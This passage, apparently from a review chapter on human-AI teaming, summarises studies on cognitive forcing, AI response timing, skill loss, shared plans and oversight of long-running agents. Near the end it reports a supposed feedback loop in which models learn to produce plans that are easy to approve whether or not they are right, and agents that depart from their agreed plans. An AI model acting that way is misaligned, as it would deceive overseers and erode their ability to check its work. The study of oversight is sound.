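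The two trained in a virtual version of the task, where they swapped jobs. While the person drilled, the robot learned when that person wanted the drilling done. While the robot placed the screws, the person could see what it expected a human partner to do. Nikolaidis and Shah compared this cross-training with a standard method in which the person stayed in one role and rewarded or penalised the robot's choices. After cross-training, people and robots worked together more smoothly, and people trusted the robot more.

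A reward shows the robot whether it acted correctly, while a demonstration also shows it what to do instead. The person learns too, because the robot's moves reveal any mistaken expectation before the real work begins. But the task had few steps and few sensible orders, so the robot could learn a preference from a handful of demonstrations. In the library, Ruth could draft one day's schedule and have the system check it against her constraints, then swap roles with it. This might show her which constraints the system had missed, though nobody has shown that the robot result extends to this kind of planning.

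### Observability, predictability and directability

In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues set out ten challenges for making automation a "team player". They argued that team members must be able to predict and redirect each other, and to make their own status and intentions clear. In 2014 Matthew Johnson and colleagues based a design method called *coactive design* on three related requirements.

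*Observability* means that teammates can see the relevant parts of a member's status and knowledge of the task. The drone's photographer should be able to see the altitude and when the pilot is about to change it. *Predictability* means that a member acts regularly enough for others to plan around it. If the pilot always reports the altitude a minute before a target, the photographer can use that minute for something else. *Directability* means that members can influence each other's actions. If the photographer needs the drone lower, the pilot should be able to change course without restarting the approach.

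Johnson's method is to find the points where one member's work depends on another's, and work out what each of them must see, predict and direct there. The requirements apply in both directions, so the pilot also needs to know whether the photographer is ready. This is more specific than asking for a transparent AI. The method would have shown that the altitude report was necessary, and left out thousands of internal details that the photographer would have no time to read.

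A system can meet one requirement and fail another. Marvin became predictable once workers had learned its errors, but they could not see how it reached an answer and could only accept or reject the answer. The AI pilot in the model-card game was easy to direct, because players could set its priorities or send it to an exact point on the map, but seven players directed it so much that they neglected their own aircraft. They often became overwhelmed, and some failed the round.

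Improving an AI can also make it less predictable, as the update example shows. In many jobs the better system will still be worth having, but its users need some time to learn how its behavior has changed.

### Teammate or tool

Shneiderman worries that the word "teammate" misleads users about who is in control, but many researchers who use the word agree that a person should be in control. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) review 133 studies and argue that people must keep the final say in areas such as healthcare and aviation. They define teaming as pursuing shared goals, dividing responsibilities, and coordinating and negotiating as the work goes on. They exclude studies in which people only used an AI-supported tool.

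By this definition, the drone crew was a team, but a worker and Marvin were not, because they never negotiated anything. Bansal and colleagues, though, describe taking advice from an AI as a simple form of human-AI team. The difference matters because readers may wrongly apply a result about advice to a crew whose members act at the same time, or the reverse. Marvin could not have delayed anyone by failing to send an update, and the AI pilot's main weakness was not a pattern of wrong answers.

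In another experiment by Cooke and colleagues, twenty drone crews all had a human pilot in another room, but the researchers told half the crews that the pilot was a computer. Team scores were practically the same (256 for crews told this, 259 for the others). People told the pilot was a computer rated it as a better team member and were keener to work with it again. They also seemed to try to control it more, as their crews made 696 suggestions against 511 in the others, though the overall difference was not statistically significant.

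These results support part of Shneiderman's concern, because what people believed about the pilot affected how they judged it even though all the pilots were human. But the experiment compared "computer" with "human" and did not test "tool" or "teammate". The deception was also imperfect. Ninety per cent of those told that the pilot was a computer later said they had at some point suspected it was a person, although the question may have suggested the idea.

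Sceptics can question whether an AI can hold a shared mental model, since a program may produce the right message without understanding the mission or caring whether it succeeds. But if sharing a model only means having compatible expectations, researchers can test whether the photographer can predict what the pilot will do next and whether the pilot can predict what she will need. The 2016 pilot apparently had a good model of flying but a poor one of its teammates' needs. With Marvin, the sharing went only one way, because workers could learn to predict Marvin but Marvin had no model of them.

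Cooke's interaction view suggests that even this test may be too strict. The expert pilot improved the crews largely by following a script, and a program that sent the same messages at the same times might help them almost as much without modelling anyone. That would probably be enough while the mission followed its usual sequence. When a new target appears and the script no longer fits, the pilot has to work out who needs to know what, and a model of the other members' jobs becomes much more useful.

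## Experiments on when and how fast the AI gives its answer

Timing matters for an AI's finished answers as well as for a drone crew's status updates. Researchers can isolate the effect of timing by giving people the same advice at different moments. Their experiments have mostly used small tasks with one proposal at a time, so they don't cover a backlog like Ruth's.

### Deciding before the AI does

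Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs make doctors stop and think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to advice from an AI. They showed 199 online participants a series of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing an ingredient that didn't need to be replaced.

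Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they decided alone and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion, clicked a button if they wanted the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it, with a message that the AI was supposedly processing the image. A comparison group worked without AI.

| Share of answers that identified the main source of carbohydrate | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
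|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64 per cent of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48 per cent under cognitive forcing. Forcing reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on those meals than they would have with no AI.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have led people to make more mistakes on meals where the AI was right. The AI was wrong on three of every 12 scored meals. The totals in the table imply that people got about 72 per cent of the other nine right with immediate suggestions and about 67 per cent under forcing. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points on a quarter of the meals and lowered it by about five points on the rest. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong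 more than about a fifth of the time. This threshold is a rough estimate from averages, and it treats all mistakes as equally bad. If approving a bad plan does much more harm than rejecting a good one, forcing can be worthwhile with a more accurate AI.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured *need for cognition*, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, to see who benefited. Forcing helped people high and low in this trait about equally to find the right ingredient when the AI had missed it. When they also had to choose the best replacement, people high in the trait improved from 2 to 11 per cent, while people low in it went from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance.

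Participants found the forcing designs more complex, rating their complexity 2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for immediate suggestions. On average, participants also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences were not statistically significant. Higher trust and liking were associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose a design by user ratings could easily pick the one that leaves people most exposed to the AI's errors.

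### Radiologists who diagnose first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the simplest kind of forcing on professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. One group saw the AI's assessment next to the X-ray from the start. The other group recorded a diagnosis before revealing the AI's assessment, and could then revise their diagnosis.

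Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's assessment agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They rarely changed their diagnosis after seeing that the AI disagreed. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but the group that saw its assessment from the start benefited only marginally from agreeing with it more, because they also accepted more of its mistakes.

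Less agreement with the AI therefore did not mean better decisions. If an AI gets 90 of 100 findings right and a radiologist working alone gets 85, she scores 90 by copying it and 85 by ignoring it. To score more than 90, she has to correct more of the AI's mistakes than she adds by overruling its correct findings. Recording her own diagnosis first protects her from copying the AI, but it doesn't show her which diagnosis is right when they differ.

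Diagnosing first took no extra time, which surprised the researchers. This is probably because a radiologist has to examine the X-ray in either case. But radiologists who diagnosed first found the AI less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. This loses some of the value of a second diagnosis, because a disagreement between a specialist and a fairly accurate AI is a good reason to have someone else look at the image.

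The order made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings. It may matter less when specialists already look carefully, but 19 participants were too few to settle this. The researchers deliberately included many X-rays on which experts disagree and counted the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the right answer, so some of the participants' "errors" may have been reasonable minority opinions.

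Fogliato and colleagues describe earlier experiments with non-experts that were also inconclusive. In one, people who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's did marginally better, and in another the order made no detectable difference.

### Ten or thirty minutes with a chatbot

People who think before consulting an AI need enough time to do so. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) varied how much time people had and when they could use an AI. The 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused if lawsuits against it were dropped. They had seven documents of varying reliability, including a leaked cost estimate and a campaign leaflet, and had to write an essay justifying their decision.

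Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. They could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, loaded with all seven documents, for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements of how trustworthy a source was, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

| Chatbot available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
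|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Given 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it only at the end. The late group had just over three minutes to use it, and 38 per cent of them said they could not use it effectively. However, the early group's essays were not significantly better than those of people who had no chatbot.

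With 30 minutes, the averages reversed, but no two groups differed significantly, so the advantage of working alone first is only a trend. There is better evidence that the extra 20 minutes helped some groups more than others. It raised the average score by 3.91 points with late access and 3.01 with none, compared with 1.22 with constant access and 0.71 with early access.

The most informative comparison is between the early and late groups in the 30-minute version, because both had 10 minutes with the chatbot and 20 without it. People in the late group added an average of 1.8 arguments that the chatbot had not given them, compared with 0.28 in the early group, who spent their 20 minutes alone after reading the chatbot's account of the case. People with constant access saw the largest number of valid arguments from the chatbot, 6.73 on average, but their essays contained only 4.42.

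People with constant access also knew less about the documents. After 30 minutes, they could summarise about two of the seven from memory, compared with three for people who had worked without a chatbot. They were also worse at judging which sources to trust (34 per cent correct, compared with 44 per cent). These measures reflect understanding more closely than the essay score does, and they matter if a council member later has to answer questions about the decision.

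With 30 minutes, people who consulted the chatbot at the end made about as many arguments as those who worked alone, but their essays were less one-sided. Before using the chatbot, eight of them had argued only against the company's offer. They then added an average of about two arguments in its favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies.

The essay score counts arguments and does not measure whether the decision was wise. A language model graded the essays, and one researcher checked its grades for 100 participants, with reasonably good agreement. A newer chatbot might also write a stronger essay from the start, which would change the scores more than what people remember. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied between groups, so participants probably would not have noticed which arrangement suited them.

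Zhi and colleagues cite research on mathematics teaching and creative writing that also favoured later access. Their own results favoured it only when people had enough time to use the AI. A battle manager with a few minutes per problem is closer to the 10-minute group, for whom waiting for the AI was the worst arrangement.

### Help on request or after a pause

The researchers in the chatbot experiment decided when help was available, but most AI tools leave this to the user. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing so with 66 people playing Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let a red car out.

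In one version, players clicked a button when they wanted help and chose how many moves the AI should make. In the other, they set a timer before the puzzle began, for example to have the AI make five moves whenever they had been idle for 10 seconds. Selecting or moving a car reset the timer. The AI always made moves from a shortest solution, so the two versions differed only in how help started.

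In both versions, each puzzle came with a budget of $3, which fell by one cent a second and by five cents for every move the AI made. Five moves cost 25 cents if they came at the click of a button and 35 cents if they came after a 10-second pause, including 10 cents for the wait.

Players did about equally well with the button and the timer, but those who used the timer had a more positive view of the AI, even when they finished with little money. Luo and colleagues mention a similar result from a study of people evaluating software for usability problems. The timing of the AI's suggestions did not affect the quality of the evaluators' analysis, but they preferred to receive a suggestion just after a possible problem appeared.

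An idle timer is a crude way to detect that someone needs help, because a player who is planning six moves ahead may not touch the mouse. If the AI then moves five cars, the position the player was planning from is gone. Players could reduce this risk by choosing a longer interval, but they could not change it during a puzzle. The timer would be riskier in work like Ruth's, where she may be using a quiet spell to form her own view of a schedule. The AI also moved the cars without teaching the player how to find the moves, so a solved puzzle is weak evidence that the player understood the solution.

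### Slow answers that seem more thoughtful

A delay can also affect how people judge an answer without helping them understand it better. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, asked 240 people to write or give advice with GPT-4o's help. Their software held back the start of each reply until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed. Every group used the same model, so the delay did not affect the quality of the replies.

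People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 (6.11). The 2-second group also found the replies less useful than the 9-second group did. But the delay did not significantly affect how many requests people sent, how often they copied the text or how much they reported trusting it.

The researchers asked the 140 people who had noticed a delay how it had affected them. Forty-three took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and 63 described little or no effect. Only five had used the wait for something useful, such as planning their next question or rereading the instructions. Participants sent five or six requests on average, so those in the 20-second group waited about two minutes in total and usually gained only a better opinion of the replies.

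Reading meaning into a pause is often sensible. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026), 150 people each played a card game with a computer partner, in which the pair had to play numbered cards in rising order without communicating. A long silence suggested that the partner's lowest card was high, and people played as if they inferred this. The inference worked because most of the computer partners waited longer when they held higher cards. In the GPT-4o experiment, by contrast, the researchers fixed the delay in advance, so it carried no information about the reply. Some current AI systems spend longer on harder problems, so their delays may be informative.

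*Worth the Wait?* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Efendić and colleagues in which people judged slow predictions from algorithms to be less accurate and relied on them less. Efendić and colleagues attribute this to people seeing prediction as easy for an algorithm and so giving it no credit for apparent effort. This might explain why the GPT-4o result was different, since writing a slogan or advising a friend looks harder. Even in the GPT-4o experiment, some people took delays, particularly the longest ones, as a sign of technical trouble, and about 7 per cent found delays frustrating or disruptive.

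Park and colleagues (2019) found that a slower algorithm could gain more trust. In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that when the algorithm's advice was accurate, a slower response led people to trust it more and follow it more often. Following accurate advice improves decisions, but the delay would make decisions worse if it also led people to follow bad advice more often.

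Jiang and colleagues tested pauses for another purpose. Their chatbot answered practical questions immediately but waited before responding to strong emotion. In conversations about careers and relationships, 50 people rated either this chatbot or one with fixed timing. The varied pauses seemed more human and led people to disclose more about themselves, and in the career conversations they also increased emotional trust. This effect might suit a counselling service, but it is of little use to someone judging a plan, because a well-timed pause can make an adviser seem attentive without improving the advice.

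Designers who add a delay should therefore be clear about its purpose. If they want users to think, they can give users something to work out before the answer appears. A delay that only makes an unchanged answer look more considered misleads users and may encourage overreliance.

### Fractions after the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) examines how people work after they lose access to an AI, rather than while they have it. In the first experiment, the researchers recruited 354 people online to solve 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 and could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers removed it without warning for the last three, then compared the results with those of people who had worked alone throughout.

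People who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, against 73 per cent for those who had not. They also skipped more of them (20 per cent against 11). Pay did not depend on correct answers, so anyone could skip a problem without losing pay, and Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence.

The first experiment probably exaggerated the difference. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who could not do fractions could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. After all exclusions, the group without AI had lost 25 per cent of its members and the AI group only 3 per cent, so more people with weak arithmetic probably remained in the AI group.

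A second experiment, with 667 recruits, corrected this by testing everyone on easy fractions before the AI appeared. The gap in the share of problems solved shrank to six points (71 per cent against 77) but remained statistically significant. The difference in skipping, 10 per cent against 7, could now be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also report supporting evidence from a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

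The loss may come mostly from a lack of practice. People without AI had just worked through about a dozen problems and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, while many in the AI group had asked the AI for answers instead. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes, so they do not show that people forgot skills they already had or that the effect would grow over months. The result is closer to Bainbridge's worry about operators who never learn to run the plant by hand than to her worry about experts whose skills fade.

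### Hints instead of answers

If direct answers deprive people of practice, hints should do less harm. After the second fraction experiment, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had used it for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the group without AI, and skipped fewer problems than those who had asked for answers. But participants chose how to use the AI, and the more motivated ones may have preferred hints. The three groups had done about equally well on a short test of easy fractions beforehand, but that is a poor measure of how much effort someone will make later. The people who had access to the AI but ignored it solved the most, 89 per cent, which also suggests that differences between people explain part of the pattern.

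Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, randomly assigned the size of the hints a simulated AI gave, and smaller hints did not work better. They analysed data from 132 people who solved logic puzzles alone for eight minutes, then with or without help for 20 minutes, then alone again. Each puzzle had six objects to put in order. On request, and for a small penalty, the AI revealed the correct position of either one object or three.

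Six objects can be arranged in 720 orders. Knowing one position leaves 120, and knowing three leaves six, even before the solver uses the puzzle's clues, so the larger hint left little to solve. People who could get the larger hint tended to perform better while they had it, and afterwards they did about as well as people who had received no help. Those who could reveal only one position did no better than the unhelped group during the help and somewhat worse afterwards. By the usual standard, neither the gain from large hints nor the later loss from small ones was statistically significant (p = 0.08 for the loss). The results are therefore weak evidence against small hints, but they don't support the idea that smaller hints protect learning.

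How often people asked for help also seemed to matter. Those who requested it on more than 40 per cent of the puzzles later placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for people of similar initial ability who had not used the AI. They also took longer per puzzle (116 seconds compared with 78). Light users did at least as well as similar people who had not used the AI. Wu and colleagues matched people by their early results but did not control how often anyone asked, so people who found the puzzles hard to learn may have asked more.

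The word "hint" also covers different kinds of help. A tutor who tells a student to find a common denominator gives her a method she can use on the next problem. A hint that gives the position of one randomly chosen object helps only with the current puzzle, and asking for it may interrupt her reasoning. Ruth would learn more about her move from being told that the lift is the bottleneck than from being told that fiction goes on Wednesday.

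### Time to think and time to wait

People who did some of the work before seeing an AI's answer relied more on their own judgement. They followed fewer wrong suggestions about meals, agreed with the AI less about X-rays and put more of their own arguments into an essay when they had half an hour. Working first did not reliably improve the final result. It helped on meals the AI got wrong, because people working alone could get about half of those right. The radiologists had less to gain, since the AI was better than they were and they seldom reconsidered.

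The results on delay appear to conflict. Buçinca's team found no significant difference between the 30-second wait and the other forcing designs, but almost nobody in Tan's experiment used a 20-second wait productively. The difference in tasks may explain this. A person waiting for advice about a meal could look at the picture and work out an answer, while someone who had just asked GPT-4o for a slogan had already left the next step to the model. The meal experiment may also have been too small to show that waiting was less effective than answering first. Until a larger study compares the two, it is safer to ask people for a provisional answer than to rely on them to think during a delay.

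The best time for the AI to give its answer also depends on what the person will have to do later. If a good enough answer is due in 10 minutes and nobody will need to revise it, the results of the chatbot experiment support using the AI from the start. Someone who will have to defend the decision or take over the work has more reason to begin alone, because people with constant access to the chatbot remembered less of the evidence. Ruth has good reason to sketch the room order herself first, since she has enough time and knows things that the system does not. She should still consult the system afterwards and take its objections seriously, or she may become as attached to her first plan as the radiologists were to their first diagnoses.

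## Shared plans, pauses and approvals when agents work for hours or weeks

In most of the timing experiments, one person judged one answer within a few minutes. An agent that works for hours or weeks makes many decisions while nobody is watching, and it bases them on goals and plans that people wrote earlier. Those people need to know whether the plans still hold and which decisions they should see before the agent continues.

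### Three teams and their written plans

*Coordination continuity* is the extent to which collaborators keep a workable basis for acting together as the work progresses. Each has to know enough about what the others are doing, and why, to take the next step, but they don't have to agree on everything. The term comes from a Microsoft Research paper by Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*. The paper draws on three groups that worked with AI in 2026.

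One small scientific team analyses large biological datasets, and its members are rarely in the same place. They kept slides, notes, data definitions and earlier work in a shared store that both people and agents could read. Before an agent wrote any analysis code, it asked the team structured questions, one at a time. In one session, three members gave three different answers to the same question. If the agent hadn't asked, it would presumably have picked one reading and built the analysis on it. The team wrote the answers into a specification before letting the agent start.

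But much of the discussion took place around the screen, and the specification left out many of the reasons that had persuaded people. When members passed agent-written code to a colleague from another field, the colleague often learned what the agent had done but not why.

A machine-learning research team planned by the quarter and in two-week sprints, with weekly meetings in between. Members thought they were pursuing the same objective but had slightly different ideas of the priorities or of what would count as success. Because they weren't arguing, nobody noticed the differences until the next meeting. Members also reported that agents had increased the team's output, which widened the gap between what the team produced and what any one person understood.

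The third group was the researchers themselves. From March to October they kept their goals, specifications and meeting transcripts in a shared repository. For a meeting with an engineering stakeholder, they wrote a file stating the goal, used one agent to turn it into a meeting plan, and had another generate a presentation from the plan. Agents consulted the goal files first, but these often stayed the same while the team's thinking developed in meetings and revisions. The repository also held the meeting transcripts, but there were 186 of them, and most of the team's own exchanges with agents were missing.

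### How a plan changes when nobody edits it

Suppose Ruth's plan for the library puts the children's room last to protect the school visits. On day four the schools cancel, but the plan stays the same. Following that instruction now serves no purpose and only crowds the lift on the final day. An agent that reads only the file will still follow it, unlike a volunteer who heard about the cancellation.

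Lindley and colleagues call facts of this kind *coordination properties*. They include whether a goal is current, whether later work has replaced a plan, and whether team members accept or oppose either. Labeling something "current" would not solve the problem, because someone has to keep the label up to date and two people may disagree about it. Storing more material may not help either. The paper cites Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), who found that files written to give agents context made the agents more expensive to run and did not generally improve their success.

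The paper describes the work as a cycle of *build, act, drift and rebuild*. The scientists built a shared basis by answering the agent's questions, and the agent acted on it by writing the code. Drift happens when people's interpretations diverge. It can be useful, since a biologist and a statistician should notice different things in the same data, but it does harm when they expect incompatible things from the next step. The machine-learning team rebuilt its shared basis at its regular meetings. Rebuilding matters most at what the researchers call *consequential moments*, when someone is about to act on a plan that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work.

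They draw eight design implications from this, which the table applies to Ruth's move.

| What the system should do | In the library move |
|---|---|
| Help people judge whether stored material still holds | Ask whether "children's room last" still applies |
| Show who can decide and check what | Send questions about the atlas cases to Ruth |
| Show uncertainty and preserve useful disagreement | Note that Ruth and the building manager rank speed differently |
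| Record the reasons for important decisions | Store "because of school visits" beside the room order |
| Make clarification and feedback part of the work | Ask what "disruption" means before drafting a schedule |
| Help the team keep up its conventions | Point out that nobody has ticked off finished rooms since Monday |
| Show a plan's status to the people it affects | Tell the drivers, but not the tea volunteers, about a new route |
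| Prompt people to rebuild before a consequential action | Stop before paying for the vans |

Nobody has tested this framework yet. It came from the three cases, so they can't confirm it. In one of them, the researchers were studying themselves, and AI tools helped analyse the two team studies. There was no comparison group, so we don't know how often an outdated plan led to a real mistake, or how many mistakes the eight features would prevent.

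*DuoSketch* (Shi, Quek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem within a single session. Twelve pairs of designers worked on a product for commuters in Singapore. The partners drew on a shared canvas, but each had a separate AI. Later AI outputs left out changes that a pair had agreed on, and the designers had to supply the decisions again. The software's design helps explain this. A designer could send part of the canvas to the AI only as a snapshot, which did not update as the pair went on drawing. The AI received the pair's conversation only if someone attached the transcript, and it had no access to what the other partner's AI had been told.

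### Language models and common ground

A new colleague who finds an old plan can ask whether it still applies, but language models have tended to carry on without asking. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues in which models generated turns in existing dialogues. The models produced fewer *grounding acts*, such as clarifying questions and acknowledgements, than people did. They appeared to assume common ground where a person would have checked for it.

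A newer test uses a joint task in which a misunderstanding leads to a visible mistake. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) paired 40 people with GPT-4.1 on a puzzle. A helper saw a pattern of four pieces and described it by text message to a worker, who had to pick them out from 24 pieces, many of which looked alike. The person was the helper in half the pairs and the worker in the rest. In half the pairs, the helper could also see the worker's progress. After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that reused the same pieces.

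Pairs reproduced the pattern more often when the helper could see the worker's progress, but they did not become more accurate from one puzzle to the next. In earlier research, human pairs who lost the shared view made up for it by talking more, but the pairs with GPT-4.1 did not use significantly more words. When the person was the helper, both sides asked for clarification and corrected misunderstandings less often without the shared view, even though they needed to do so more.

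Two examples from the chat logs may explain why. One person placed a piece and asked the AI helper, "is that right?" The AI replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and moved on to the next piece instead of asking for a description of the board. Another person had to tell the AI worker to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, and repeat this when the same piece came up in the next puzzle. The AI couldn't be sure the piece would need turning again, but it didn't ask.

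The person usually adapts to the AI. Some participants began to call the pieces by the AI software's identification numbers, which they had to look up or remember. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues, 2026) reports similar accounts from 16 interviews with designers, developers and other practitioners. When an exchange went wrong, it was mostly the person who had to work out what the AI had misunderstood, supply the missing assumption and steer it back to the task. People also contribute to the problem. Lindley and colleagues cite research showing that people give AI models infrequent and poor feedback.

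GPT-4.1 is several generations old, and Poelitz and colleagues warn that other models, prompts or interfaces could produce different results. The scientific team's agent also asked useful questions once the workflow required them, so at least part of the weakness is in default behaviour rather than ability. Training may be one reason for the default. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, point out that developers often train models on people's preferences between single responses. A clarifying question can easily lose to a finished answer in that comparison, even if it would have saved an hour of corrections later. Theirs is a position paper, which argues for this effect but does not measure its size.

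### Repairing a misread request

In the earlier example of a poster meant to appeal to a five-year-old, suppose the client finds the AI's version too childish. The problem could be the pictures, the colours, the lettering or the amount of text. If she types "make it less childish", the AI may change the lettering, which she liked, and leave the cartoons. Subramonyam and colleagues propose *conceptual repair*, in which she corrects the interpretation that produced the poster instead of repeatedly asking for new versions.

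She can do this in three ways. She can add facts about the situation, for example that children will see the poster from across a school hallway. She can redirect the reasoning by telling the AI to think of a children's museum instead of a birthday party. Or she can change the interpretation directly by saying that readability matters more than novelty.

The best of these depends on how precisely she has located the problem. If she only feels that something is off, she should first ask the AI what it took "appealing" to mean or compare two versions. If she knows the text is too small, she can just say so. The repair is finished when the remaining differences no longer affect the task, even if she and the AI would still describe the poster differently.

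Subramonyam and colleagues apply the idea to an existing tool that writes quiz questions from textbook passages. An evaluation of the tool had found that the AI had trouble identifying what to focus on. In their version, which they did not build or test, the tool would list its criteria for importance, such as how often a name appears. The teacher could delete that criterion and give more weight to causes and mechanisms, and the tool would use the revised list to write its next questions. They also say that such a list may not accurately describe what happens inside the model, so a teacher should check that editing a criterion changes the questions.

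This kind of repair is especially useful with an agent that works for days, because if Ruth corrects one schedule by hand, the next may contain the same misreading. Sumner treated recurring faults in the Bun port the same way.

### Planning together with the agent

Co-planning can catch some misreadings before the agent acts on them. Many people now try to prevent them with very detailed instructions. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals who were early AI adopters to write two briefs for a long project, one for a colleague and one for an AI. Participants gave the colleague a "compass", meaning a goal and the freedom to find a route, and gave the AI "railway tracks", with explicit steps, selected background material and compulsory check-ins.

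One participant gave the AI the same brief as the colleague, but also asked it to report daily on what it had learned, where it was stuck, what it would do the next day and whether its thinking had changed. The participant expected an AI to "just steamroll right ahead" without such an instruction.

A brief that fixes the agent's path in advance, like railway tracks, requires its writer to foresee every ambiguity before work begins, and it has more lines that can go out of date. Petridis and colleagues report that participants in their study would prefer an AI that first examined the goal with them and objected to unclear requests. They suggest that agents should produce a rough draft of the outcome, do a quick test run of the whole process, and check in when they reach a milestone or an ambiguity. No agent carried out any of the briefs, so the study shows what experienced users believe agents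 need, but not which brief would have led to better work.

For the library, the agent might begin co-planning by asking Ruth what counts as disruption. It then drafts a one-page outline with two room orders and the reason for each. Ruth chooses one, adds the atlas cases and writes down why the children's room goes last. The agent tries the plan on a single room, and they revise the loading times. When a van breaks down on day three, the agent proposes a change to the same outline and marks any of Ruth's reasons that the change would affect. Planning this way lets Ruth learn how the plan works while it is still short and easy to change.

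The scientific team worked in much this way, alternating between planning and questions until they had a final plan. Members reported leaving the sessions with a common language and a clearer idea of where the work stood, but nobody measured whether they understood the agent's later code faster.

A good plan can also give people false confidence, because an agent may depart from it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026) in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Someone who helped write the plan may be even more inclined to do so. Software can compare the agent's log with the plan and list the differences, so that the person only has to judge whether they matter.

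### Before, during and after the agent's work

Lindley and colleagues report that Dhanorkar and colleagues distinguish four forms of oversight in software development with agents: control in advance, co-planning, real-time monitoring, and review afterwards. Each gives the person different information and makes different demands on them.

Ruth could set limits in advance, such as forbidding the agent to spend money or write to the schools. This takes her a minute, but it covers only the risks she thinks of. If she monitors the agent as it works, she may catch a mistake within seconds, but she can't do much else, and the agent produces steps faster than she can follow them. If she waits for the finished result, she can read it when it suits her and has the most information, but by then the agent may have done a lot of work based on one bad choice.

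*Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) focuses on that last problem. *Deliberate pacing* means adjusting when and how an agent proceeds so that people have a real chance to oversee it. In the paper's example, an agent chooses a dependency (outside software that a program relies on) and then, without asking anyone, writes the components that use it and the tests for those components.

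Suppose the developer learns at the final review that the dependency's makers have stopped maintaining it. The code runs and the tests pass, but replacing the dependency means rewriting both. If the agent had paused when it chose the dependency, the developer could have named another in one sentence. Pausing much earlier, before the agent had worked out what the program needed, would not have helped, because the developer would have had little basis for a decision. The best time to pause is after the agent has compared the candidates and before it builds on one of them.

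A later review can't always make up for skipping an earlier one. A developer who reads the finished code can check that it does what the requirements say, but may have no way to tell that the requirements misstate what users want. In that case, someone has to review the requirements directly, preferably before any code is written.

Deliberate pacing is still a proposal, based on a review of 20 sources, eight of them academic, about why people choose to slow down software development. The search included phrases from movements such as slow food and slow travel. Apart from a few sources on AI coding, the literature assumes that developers write the code themselves and can think as they write. When an agent writes the code, developers lose that time to think. The sources therefore offer good questions to ask at a pause, such as whether a feature or dependency is worth adding, but no evidence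 that pausing an agent improves oversight. Reichel and colleagues plan to compare pauses before implementation with continuous monitoring and with later review.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents already pause often to ask for permission to run a command or change a file. Mitchell and colleagues describe the result as *approval fatigue*, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. The requests look alike, and nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 60 requests a day. Approving each one after a ten-second glance takes 10 minutes, while checking each one properly for two minutes takes two hours. Glancing saves the user 110 minutes a day and has no obvious downside until a harmful request arrives.

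Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, claiming that overseeing agents wears away the attention and skill the overseer needs. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers may count approvals as a sign of success and train later models on them. If tired users approve whatever is short and confident, those models could learn to produce plans that are easy to approve, whether or not the plans are right. The paper gives no evidence that this has happened.

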